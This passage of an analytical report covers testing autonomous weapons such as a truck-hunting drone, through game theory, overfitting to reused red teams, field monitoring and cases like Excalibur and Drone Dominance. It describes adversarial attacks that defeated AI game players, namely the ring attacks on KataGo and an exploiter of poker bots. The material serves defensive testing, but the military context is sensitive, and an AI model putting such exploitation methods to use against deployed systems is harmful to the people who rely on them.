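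The robot in this model can't detect the sensors. McMahan and colleagues warn that if it could, their plans would no longer be the best ones, because the robot never checks whether a path is being watched before taking it. The depot commander's lookouts make a similar check, so testers need a method whose options are whole policies that can react during an attack.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such a method, called policy-space response oracles. For the drone, it would work as follows:

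1. The drone and the enemy each start with one policy, which acts at random.
2. A simulator plays every drone policy against every enemy policy and records the average results in a table.
3. A program calculates from the table how much weight each policy should get. It may use an equilibrium or another rule.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy for each side against opponents drawn according to those weights.
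5. The new policies join the table, the simulator plays the missing pairings, and the process repeats.

Step 4 is the best-response training described in an earlier section, except that the learner faces a changing mixture of opponents and the drone learns too. Lanctot and colleagues found that a policy trained against opponents chosen only by equilibrium weights may cope badly with situations that those opponents never create, so they guarantee every policy a small share of the training games.

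The stopping rule is less reliable than in the double-oracle method, because training can miss a best response. Filling the table can also take too much simulation. With 20 policies on each side, 1,000 simulated attacks for each of the 400 pairings, and ten minutes per attack, one machine would need more than seven years. The method may also need many rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the double-oracle method has to add all three moves before it can stop, and Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved that its running time can grow exponentially with the size of some games. Researchers are trying to reduce the amount of simulation, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

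### How much each opponent should count

Once testers have a collection of opponents, they have to decide how much each one counts towards the drone's score. A plain average depends on which opponents the testers happened to collect. Suppose an old and a new version of the drone have these success rates:

| | Nets | Decoys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drone | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| New drone | 50% | 60% | 55% |

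If training then produces three more opponents that use nets in almost the same way, the old drone's average rises to 70% and the new drone's falls to 52%, even though neither drone has changed.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to prevent this. It takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, as does the Nash equilibrium, the kind used here. The steps are:

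1. Put the results of every drone against every opponent in a table.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game in which one player picks a mixture of drones and the other picks a mixture of opponents.
3. Find the equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads the weights most evenly.
4. Score each drone by its average success against the opponents, using their equilibrium weights.

In the example, the equilibrium gives half the weight to nets and half to decoys. If there are four near-identical net users, each gets an eighth of the weight, and both drones still score 55%.

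Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. Several programs had appeared to beat the human on average, but the human tied with the best of them under this method. They concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs.

Ties like this are common because every option used in an equilibrium does equally well against the other side's equilibrium mixture. They can mislead an army that can field only one version of the drone. Both versions score 55% against an enemy who uses nets and decoys equally, but an enemy who knows which version he faces can hold the old one to 30% and the new one only to 50%. The army should therefore buy the new one.

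Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the weights are only as good as the collection of opponents. They also show that a small change in the results can make the equilibrium jump from one mixture to another. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that it can't give important tasks extra weight. For example, a tactic that endangers civilians could get no weight because another tactic reduces the drone's hit rate more. Testers would have to set a separate requirement for it.

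### Nature as an opponent

Statisticians also use minimax to justify randomization in experiments that involve no enemy. *A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) traces this approach to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of 1950. The approach treats an experiment as a zero-sum game in which the tester chooses a design and nature then chooses the facts that would make that design most misleading. Nature here is an imaginary opponent that represents whatever the tester doesn't know.

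For example, if flights are in random order, the schedule has no regular pattern that could coincide with an afternoon heat haze. Wu (1981), in *On the Robustness and Efficiency of Some Randomized Designs*, showed that several standard randomized designs are robust in this sense when the tester's model is wrong, and Li (1983), in *Minimaxity for Randomized Designs*, generalized some of the results. *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* (2013) similarly concludes that complete randomization gives the smallest worst-case variance when testers know nothing about how the test conditions affect the outcome.

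Testers usually have some background knowledge, though. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* (2013) argues that unrestricted randomization is best only when no reliable background knowledge exists. The drone's testers know that light matters, so they can use blocking to give each version the same number of flights at dusk. According to *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* (2019), Wu's result rules out such balancing if robustness is the only aim, so testers have to accept a trade-off between balance and robustness.

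Banerjee and colleagues model that trade-off with an experimenter who has his own beliefs but must also convince a sceptical audience. In their model, a standard randomized trial with N participants leads to a decision whose expected success rate is at most √(1/N) below that of a perfectly informed one, or 10 percentage points with 100 participants. A fixed assignment can do worse by an amount that does not shrink as the trial grows, because some sceptic can always suspect a pattern in it. But a fixed assignment can be the best choice when there are few participants and the experimenter trusts his own beliefs. With 24 flights, the randomized trial's maximum loss is about 20 points, which may be too large for the guarantee to help someone choose between two drones.

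The guarantee requires that the facts not depend on the result of the draw, which is a safe assumption for a heat haze. Similarly, the enemy must not learn which weakness the testers repaired.

### Forecasting the enemy's choice

Minimax ignores what intelligence officers know about the enemy's intentions. Adversarial risk analysis, a method developed by the statisticians David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks, uses that knowledge without assuming that the officers can read the enemy's mind. For the drone, the analysis would have four steps:

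1. The testers write down their own losses, as in the two-weakness table.
2. Analysts describe how the enemy might decide, including what each tactic costs him, what he hopes to gain and which repair he expects. They give ranges and probabilities where they are unsure.
3. A computer draws many possible enemies from those ranges and works out what each would do. The share that exploit A becomes the forecast, q.
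4. The testers choose the repair with the lowest expected loss under that forecast.

Suppose 60% of the simulated enemies exploit A. Testing A then has an expected loss of 3.6 and testing B has one of 6.4, so the testers choose A. Their expected loss is lower than the minimax plan's 4.5, but if the forecast is wrong and the enemy always exploits B, they lose 6.

The analysts don't need a precise forecast for this decision, because testing A is better whenever q is above 5/13, or about 38%. They should test A whether q is 50% or 90%. The second step is harder because the enemy's choice depends on what he thinks the testers will do, which depends on what he thinks they expect of him. Analysts have to stop this chain of reasoning somewhere, and the forecast may depend on where they stop.

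### Objections

The losses in such tables are guesses, but testers can check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. In the two-weakness game, the 9/13 plan has a lower worst-case expected loss than the fixed plan unless the loss estimated at 10 is really above 15. If testers can't tell whether it is, they know which estimate to improve first. A missing row or column is more serious than a wrong estimate, because the guarantee of 4.5, like the limit from a worst-case search, covers only the listed tactics.

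Minimax can also be too pessimistic. If the enemy never thinks of decoys and relies on staggered stops, testing A would let through two convoys, while the minimax plan would let through an average of 4.5. Testers can instead trust the forecast partially. Banerjee and colleagues give a weight λ to the experimenter's own expectation and 1 − λ to the worst case. With the forecast of 60%, the testers should always test A if λ is above about 0.64, and otherwise use the 9/13 plan. Choosing λ makes the testers state how much they trust the forecast, which would otherwise stay implicit.

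The minimax plan keeps the army's expected loss to at most 4.5 whatever the enemy does, provided the table is right and the draw stays secret. This limit holds even if the enemy commander panics, copies his neighbour or misunderstands the drone. The forecasts are more sensitive to irrationality, because they depend on a model of how he decides.

War isn't zero-sum either. *Challenges in Applying Game Theory to the Domain of Information Warfare* rejects minimax for its purposes because minimax assumes that the opponent values every outcome in exactly the opposite way. An enemy commander may avoid the most damaging tactic because it would use up fuel or turn the local population against him. The limit of 4.5 still holds, since it depends only on the army's own losses, but the army may be protecting itself against a tactic he would never use. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning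 Games* (2022) identifies a class of games that need not be zero-sum, but where the planner can still find the best mixed strategy by solving a related zero-sum game. Its examples include a security patrol.

In a zero-sum game, information about the repair can only help the enemy. But when the two sides share some interests, an army might gain by announcing that it has fixed A, if this persuades the enemy to give up an attack that would have badly harmed both sides.

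### Use in weapons programmes

No public source shows a weapons programme choosing its tests by solving a minimax, equilibrium or Stackelberg game, though a classified programme may have done so. The closest public examples are research projects that use the game between weapon and enemy to plan how a robot or an aircraft should act. A DARPA programme and an Air Force Research Laboratory contract helped to fund the double-oracle work, and the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites a study of air combat between groups of drones. Much less evidence supports using the game between tester and enemy in a real programme. That evidence consists of mathematical proofs and invented examples like the two-weakness table, and no published trial compares a weapon tested this way with one tested conventionally.

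## Overfitting to the same red team

An army that has built a good red team will want to use it again for every new version of a weapon. The team already knows the range and its safety rules, and its results are easy to compare across tests. But the developer also learns from each test and eventually fixes every weakness this team can find. The weapon then passes even though other opponents could still defeat it. Statisticians call this overfitting, meaning that the design suits the test better than the conditions the test is supposed to represent.

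Suppose ten tactics each defeat the truck-hunting drone in 80% of attempts, and the red team knows four of them. In each round, the team tries each of its four tactics ten times. The developer then studies the results and completely fixes one of the weaknesses.

| Round | Tactics that still work | Red team's success rate | Success rate of an enemy who picks one of the ten at random |
|---|---|---|---|
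| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 9 | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 8 | 40% | 64% |
| 4 | 7 | 20% | 56% |
| 5 | 6 | 0% | 48% |

In the fifth round, the red team fails in all 40 attempts, and the formula used earlier for 60 trials gives a 95% upper limit of 7.2% on the defeat rate. The drone has improved by only 32 points against the random enemy, compared with the 80 points the red team measured. An enemy who keeps trying until he finds a working tactic can still defeat the drone 80% of the time.

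The first round gave a fair estimate because the red team's four tactics were typical of the ten. The later rounds didn't, because the developer had chosen his repairs by looking at the same tactics the team would use next.

### Why a reused test loses its error bounds

Machine-learning developers have the same problem with test data. They usually build a model with one part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest, called the holdout. If they use the holdout only once, the measured accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the holdout. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the holdout in a "vault" until the end, because a model built with knowledge of earlier scores is no longer independent of the holdout.

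Suppose contestants must judge whether each of 100 pictures shows a truck, and the organizers report every entry's score. A contestant who has never seen the pictures fills in 101 answer sheets by tossing a coin. Each sheet gets about 50 answers right, give or take a few. He reverses all the answers on the sheets that scored below 50, which raises the average score to about 54. His final entry gives each picture the answer that most of the sheets now give. It gets about 79 right, well outside the usual margin of error of 10 points, but it would do no better than a coin toss on new pictures.

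Each score revealed a little about the correct answers, and the contestant combined what he had learned. Statisticians can correct for 102 entries if the contestant fixes them all in advance, but that correction doesn't work here because he chose the last entry after seeing the other scores. Using earlier results to choose the next test on the same data is called adaptive data analysis.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a reusable holdout that limits how much each answer reveals. The developer can use the training data freely but can consult the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares a model's average result on the two sets. If the averages are close, the program reveals only that. If they differ, which is a sign of overfitting, it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

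The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of times it can detect overfitting before its guarantee expires grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this limit.

Another argument by Dwork and colleagues is easier to apply to weapons. If a developer has received only k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible sets of answers, and each leads him to one design. If a bad design has a probability β of passing the test by luck, the probability that he ends up with a bad design that passes is therefore at most

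2^k × β

Suppose the drone's testers draw 60 attack scenarios at random from those they expect in war, then use the same 60 for every version. As in the earlier calculation for 60 trials, β is (1 − p)^60 for a drone with a true defeat rate of p. After five rounds of feedback, the sixth version survives all of them. The limit on its defeat rate depends on what the developer learned in the earlier rounds:

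| Feedback after each round | Possible sets of feedback | 95% upper limit on the defeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.9% |
| Whether the drone did better than last time | 2^5 = 32 | 10.2% |
| Number of defeats out of 60 | 61^5, or about 845 million | 32.5% |

If the developer also watches a video of every defeat, the method gives no useful limit. These figures assume he uses the feedback in the worst possible way, so the true defeat rate may be much lower. But they also assume that the 60 scenarios represent what the enemy will do. If all 60 come from a red team that knows four tactics, limiting the feedback can't reveal anything about the other six.

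### Poker programs that were worse than folding

Game-playing programs show how little can be learned from a good record against familiar opponents. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested programs that had competed in an annual contest for two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. The contest measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 of these units per hand. In 2016, fewer than 24 of these units separated the top three programs in their matches against one another.

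Lisý and Bowling built an attacker that could look up how a poker program would play any possible hand. The attacker used the program's bets to work out which hands the program was likely to hold, then chose its own bet by looking one move ahead. The attacker's winnings are a lower limit on the program's exploitability.

| Program | Most the attacker won per hand | Compared with folding every hand |
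|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 | 6.7 times as much |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 | 6.4 times as much |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 5.4 times as much |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 | 4.4 times as much |

Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the contest but lost more to the attacker. The winner of the 2016 contest was not among the programs tested.

Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the programs' shortcut of treating similar hands as identical, and their study doesn't show that developers had tuned the programs to beat one another. The leading programs all used some version of the shortcut, which may be why none could exploit the others' mistakes. A red team that shares the developer's assumptions could miss the same weaknesses.

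A new attacker can also miss weaknesses. Against a program without this shortcut, the attacker lost 536 per hand with only a few bet sizes, although a perfect opponent with the same bets would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403.

### Defending Go programs against known attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied repairs directly. They tested three defences against the ring attack on KataGo described earlier, then trained new attackers against each defended program:

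- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. As new attacks appeared, he added positions from those as well.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it then learned to beat that attacker.
- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

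More search steps per move make the program stronger, so the table gives the number used for each result. Above about 64 steps, KataGo plays better than any human.

| Defended program | New attacker | Search steps | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | New trick | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
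| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new trick, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rules then prevented it from recapturing. In February 2024, its developer added positions from this trick and from the December ring attack, but another ring attack beat the May version.

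The nine rounds most closely resemble a weapons programme with a permanent red team. By the end, the defended program lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers. The separately trained attacker had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, yet it won 81% of games at 512 search steps. The defence did help, since this attacker won only 4% at 4,096 steps, where the original attack had won 97% against the undefended KataGo. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of its games when the defended program played at a much stronger setting.

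Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People found them about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one variation to the next. The earlier example, in which one repair removes one tactic, may therefore be too optimistic. If engineers teach the drone to ignore a heated decoy of one shape, the red team may stop testing decoys even though a slightly different one still works.

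Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A programme manager with a limited budget will therefore be tempted to pay for repairs and rerun the old attacks, which produces good test results for little money.

### Evidence that reuse does little harm

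Studies of image recognition have found much less overfitting than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues closely followed the original collection methods to gather new test pictures for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two sets of labelled pictures that researchers had reused for years. The ranking of the models stayed almost exactly the same, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old pictures corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

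Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred contests run by the company Kaggle, in which competitors repeatedly see their scores on a public leaderboard. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting when they used fresh test data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic tuning, which evaluates many settings on the same data, and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of runs and some in the other 40%.

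*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that reusing a test may cause less overfitting when competing models are alike. If they make nearly the same mistakes, another score reveals little new about the test. Real patterns in the data may also limit overfitting. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) simulated a contestant who tunes his entry to a fully disclosed leaderboard. He overfitted strongly when the answers were shuffled, leaving nothing real to learn, but only moderately with genuine data. Similarly, a drone developer who responds to a defeat by installing a better camera may improve the drone against tactics that the red team never tried.

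These results don't transfer easily to a red team. Recht and colleagues' new pictures came from the same kind of source as the old ones, while a new enemy may attack in a completely different way. Their studies also measured average accuracy. A model that classifies 95% of old pictures and 94% of new ones correctly has hardly overfitted, but an enemy who can reproduce the 6% it gets wrong will fool it every time. A typical image test set also has at least 10,000 examples and returns a single score, while a red team might have four tactics and show the developer exactly how each one works.

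The Go experiments are a closer comparison because they involved an opponent that searched for weaknesses. But that opponent could play any number of games against a frozen program, while an enemy may see the drone only in combat. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment with a weapon, in which a familiar red team and a new one attack the same repaired version.

### The Drone Dominance contests

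The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme comes close to a public example of repeated weapons tests. It plans to spend $1.1 billion on small attack drones, choosing suppliers through a series of contests called Gauntlets. Soldiers pilot the drones, so these aren't tests of fully autonomous weapons, but the rules favour automatic target recognition and drones that can finish a mission after losing their radio link.

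The contest changed between rounds. Drones in Gauntlet I, held early in 2026, looked for stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away without jamming, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) set out plans for Gauntlet II to include moving targets, ranges of up to 20 kilometres, building interiors, and jamming of radio and satellite navigation. Companies did not know all the scenarios in advance, but the organisers encouraged them to improve their drones between the June qualifier and the main event.

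Gauntlet II took place in Colorado from August 24 to September 2. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All 11 types in the long-range contest reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones in Gauntlet I had reached 10.

Some of that improvement may reflect experience with the contest. All but four of the 19 companies had a connection to Gauntlet I, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*. But the qualifier had also removed 30 weaker companies, and the new missions would have limited the value of tuning a drone to the old ones. Skycutter, which scored 99.3 in Gauntlet I with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, came fourth in the long-range contest in Gauntlet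 II and missed the leaderboard for close-quarters fighting. It faced different missions and rivals, so this result alone isn't evidence of overfitting.

Three electronic warfare companies tried to disrupt the drones in Gauntlet II, according to LB.ua's *РЕБ української Phantom Defense випробували у США в межах програми Drone Dominance* (2026). One of them, Ukraine's Phantom Defense, brought several jammers and a device that intercepts drones' video signals. Phantom Defense says it jammed drones successfully, but 24tv.ua's *Украинские силы РЭБ подавляли сигналы дронов на военной базе США* notes that the company published no number or success rate. None of these accounts mentions target crews who chose how to hide or flee, or reports whether the jamming teams changed their methods after seeing what worked.

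The programme invited Phantom Defense back for later events and planned a semi-persistent test site for the next phase, possibly with jamming and other defences against drones. Companies could adapt their designs there in weeks, which should help them fix weaknesses quickly, but they could also learn to beat the particular jammers at the site.

Limits on radio signals at test ranges add to this risk. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, a programme official acknowledged that these limits make realistic jamming tests difficult and offered no quick solution. If a range never allows one kind of jamming, companies can ignore that kind in every round without losing points.

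The programme publishes a leaderboard but limits some feedback by keeping its scoring method secret, which makes it harder to tune a drone to the formula. The organisers of Top Drone, a Pentagon contest for drone pilots, plan to report performance privately to senior leaders (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its ‘Top Drone’ competitions*). But a company still learns what to repair when it watches its own drone lose contact near a jammer.

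### Fresh teams and limited feedback

A held-out red team is one whose methods and findings the developer does not see until the final test. Such a team helps only if its knowledge differs from the earlier team's. In the ten-tactic example, suppose the held-out team also knows four tactics and learned them independently. The chance that they are the same four the developer has already countered is 1 in 210, so the team will almost certainly find a weakness. But if both teams trained at the same school and know the same four, the held-out team will find nothing.

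Once the developer has seen a held-out team's results, the team is no longer held out for the next version. Testers can deal with this by rotating teams. If each team independently knows four of the ten tactics, three teams together will miss an average of 2.2 tactics, and five teams will miss 0.8. But a new team may spend its first week making mistakes that an experienced enemy would avoid.

Testers can keep the familiar team and use a new one to check for overfitting. Suppose both teams face the old drone and its update, with these success rates for the drone:

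| | Familiar team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Old drone | 50% | 45% |
| Updated drone | 85% | 55% |
| Improvement | 35 points | 10 points |

The two teams did about equally well against the old drone, so the new team isn't much better. The update gained 25 points more against the familiar team than against the new one, which suggests that most of the repairs were specific to the familiar team's methods. As in the earlier experiment with eight red teams, testers would need several new teams to be sure.

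Limited feedback is harder to use in weapons testing than in a data contest. Developers can't repair a weakness if they learn only that the drone failed, and an army shouldn't send soldiers to war with a drone whose known faults it has hidden from the engineers. The familiar team can tell the developers everything during development, while the held-out team can report only a pass or fail until the army decides whether to field the drone, and then hand over its full findings. If the army orders repairs based on those findings, it needs another held-out team to test the repaired version.

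### Estimating what both teams missed

Testers can also use two teams to estimate how many weaknesses neither has found. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from biologists, who estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. For a weapon, two teams attack the same version separately, and nobody repairs anything until both have finished.

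Suppose team A finds 12 weaknesses and team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Team A found 6 of team B's 10, or 60%. If the teams worked independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, team A probably found about 60% of all the weaknesses. The estimated total is therefore

N = (12 × 10)/6 = 20

Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 weaknesses, which leaves about four unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A common approximation gives a 95% range that extends up to about 25 weaknesses in total, so anywhere from none to about nine could remain unfound.

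Teams that share methods make the estimate too low. If their common training had led them to 8 of the same weaknesses instead of 6, the estimated total would fall to 15. They would have found 14 between them, and the testers would expect only one more. The same error occurs if some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Teams that divide the work, with one attacking the radio and the other the camera, make the estimate too high because they are unlikely to find the same weaknesses.

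The testers also have to decide when two findings count as the same weakness. If they conclude that one of the six matches is two different tricks, only five matches remain and the estimate rises to 24. The Go attacks show how hard this decision can be, since variations that looked similar to people were different enough to beat a program trained against earlier ones.

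## Testing after fielding, as the enemy adapts

Even several good red teams may miss some of a weapon's weaknesses, and the enemy will look for them once the weapon is in use. When the enemy finds one, the weapon's hit rate falls. An army that records its engagements can notice the fall and respond, so it can keep testing a weapon long after accepting it.

### The Excalibur shell

The best-known example is Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell guided by GPS. The gun crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but the enemy adapted to it and Ukrainian observers counted its hits.

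Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Congress in his written *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024) that 70% of the shells hit their targets at first, but only 6% did after six weeks, as Russian forces adapted their jamming. He credited the example to Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence institute. When Patt spoke at the hearing, he gave the period as "a few months", according to Defense One's *Today's battles happen at the pace of software* (2024).

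Press accounts rely on confidential Ukrainian reports. The Washington Post obtained some of these, and the Sun Journal reprinted its story. A New York Times reporter saw one report and heard another described, according to The Japan Times (2024). Kyiv Post repeats The New York Times's figures, which come from nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts.

| Account | Early hit rate | Later hit rate | Time between them |
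|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| Patt, at the hearing | 70% | 6% | A few months |
| Washington Post | Above 50% | Below 10% | Several months |
| New York Times | 55% | 6% | January to August 2023 |

The accounts agree that the shell's hit rate fell below 10%, but they differ on how quickly. The Ukrainian assessment also warned that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that many landed unobserved. If three of 50 observed shells had hit in August, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 1% to 17%. Even 17% would be a steep fall from 55%.

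The cause is less certain. The assessment blamed jamming, but Kyiv Post points out that crews may have entered wrong coordinates or target heights, or skipped steps in the shell's slow programming. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and nobody has explained why.

Ukraine's JDAMs, bombs with GPS guidance kits, went through a cycle of adaptation in 2023. According to the Washington Post, they arrived in February and began missing within weeks, in some cases by more than a kilometre. Ukraine reported the problem and received improved guidance systems in May. Russia then added countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July, though it exceeded 60% for much of the year.

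### Interceptors built for slower targets

A more recent example is the air war over Ukraine, where a Ukrainian state agency started a competition in April 2024 for drones that could intercept other drones. Interceptors had to hit targets at speeds of up to 150 km/h, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Russia later began sending jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones. These figures come from *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, a summary of *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). An interceptor that met the 2024 requirements could have been too slow two years later.

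Ukraine's defenses partly recovered within months. Muchitsch (2026) reports in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* that Ukraine intercepted 50 to 60% of jet-powered drones in early summer and nearly 80% by December. The later figure comes from Ukraine's own general staff. None of these accounts separates autonomous interceptors from piloted ones.

Autonomy is partly a response to countermeasures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes Ukraine giving drones more autonomy to avoid Russian jamming. A drone that needs no radio link gives a jammer less to attack, so the enemy has more reason to deceive its camera. The analyst Thomas Withington says in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that "any advantage you get is temporary" in electronic warfare.

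### From a falling hit rate to a repair

For the truck-hunting drone, testing after fielding would be a loop with six steps:

1. **Log every engagement.** Crews record the time, place, software version, target and result, including "unknown" when nobody saw what happened.
2. **Detect a drop.** Analysts compare recent results with the rate they expected from earlier tests.
3. **Find the cause.** They check whether the drop affects every unit, examine videos and wreckage, and try to reproduce the failures on a range.
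4. **Change the system.** Engineers alter the software, the sensors or the crews' tactics.
5. **Retest.** Testers check that the change works and has not damaged anything else.
6. **Release it.** Units receive the update, and the logging continues.

The third step, working out why performance fell, can be the hardest. Ukraine began intercepting fewer Russian missiles in early 2024, after Russia had spent months probing its air defences and while Ukraine was running short of supplies, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Strikes More Effective as Ukraine Exhausts Defenses* (2024). The interception rate alone could not show whether Russia had found a gap in the defences, which would call for new tactics, or the launchers were empty, which would call for more missiles.

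The army also has to complete this loop faster than the enemy completes its own. Suppose the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 60 days, and each one reduces the drone's success rate from 70% to 50% until the army releases a repair. If detection takes 8 days, diagnosis 7, the repair 14, retesting 7 and release 4, the drone spends 40 of the 60 days at 50%, and its success rate averages 57%. If release takes three months instead of 4 days because of approvals, each repair arrives after the enemy has introduced the next countermeasure.

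Patt sees software approval as a major bottleneck, and told Congress that the Pentagon's process can take months or years. He also reported that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieved about 50% efficiency with their drones, while units that depended on companies for changes struggled to reach 20%. That comparison probably overstates the value of fast updates, because units that can recruit programmers may also have better pilots and equipment.

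### How many engagements it takes to notice

Hit rates vary by chance, so analysts need a rule for deciding when a run of misses has some other cause. One such rule is the cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence until the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the drone normally succeeds in 70% of engagements, and analysts want to know if the rate falls to 50%. They score each result by how much likelier it would be at 50% than at 70%, using natural logarithms:

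- hit: log(0.50/0.70) = −0.34
- miss: log(0.50/0.30) = +0.51

They add each score to a running total, C, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

C_new = max(0, C_old + score)

For example, five engagements might go like this:

| Result | Hit | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

While the drone is working normally, hits keep pulling the total back towards zero, but once the hit rate falls, the total tends to rise. The alarm sounds when the total reaches log(1,000), or about 6.9, a threshold that makes the average gap between false alarms at least 1,000 engagements.

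The time to detect a real fall depends on how fast the total rises. At a 50% success rate, half of the engagements add 0.51 and half subtract 0.34, which averages 0.087 per engagement with unrounded scores. Statisticians call this average the information per engagement. The expected delay is roughly

log(1,000)/(information per engagement) = 6.9/0.087 ≈ 80 engagements

A fall to 6%, the figure reported for Excalibur, is much easier to detect. On a chart designed for that fall, each engagement provides an average of 0.93, and the delay is about 8 engagements. The table shows the delays for four falls, each with its own chart.

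| Success falls from 70% to | Engagements to detect it | At 10 engagements a day | At 40 engagements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 306 | One month | Nearly eight years |
| 50% | 80 | Eight days | Two years |
| 30% | 20 | Two days | Six months |
| 6% | 8 | One day | Ten weeks |

The formula is approximate because it treats the total as climbing steadily from zero, and cautious because the threshold produces fewer false alarms than intended. For the fall to 50%, a more exact calculation puts false alarms more than 10,000 engagements apart. Analysts who would accept one false alarm per 1,000 engagements could lower the threshold to about 4 and detect the fall in about 40 engagements. But engagements are rarely independent, so it is worth keeping the threshold somewhat higher than that.

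Analysts also have to decide what size of fall to look for. The chart designed for a fall to 50% takes about 15 engagements to detect a fall to 6%, about twice as long as the chart designed for 6%. The chart designed for 6% would almost never detect a fall to 50%, because each hit subtracts so much from the total. Analysts can run both charts if they accept more false alarms.

A warning sign may still be worth investigating before it reaches any threshold. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) found that 12.5% of Russia's Shahed attack drones hit their targets between March 1 and May 12, but 18% did in the first 12 days of May. It suggested that Russia might be learning to avoid Ukraine's defences. Twelve days was a short period on which to base that conclusion, but waiting for certainty would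 have given Russia longer to benefit from anything it had learned.

### What American guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook calls this work post-acceptance testing. According to the guidebook, future autonomous systems will probably need it because their uses are often too complex to test completely in advance and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends collecting logs, telemetry and users' comments, running regular tests in realistic scenarios, and having red teams attack the fielded system. It also warns that the testing takes staff and money for as long as the weapon is in service, can disrupt operations, and creates data that the army has to protect.

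The guidebook's section on post-acceptance testing does not say how large a drop should trigger an investigation or how soon anyone must respond. Its advice on AI models partly addresses this by telling teams to specify acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. If the drone's programme office had written down "investigate below 60%", the office would find it harder to explain away a rate of 55%.

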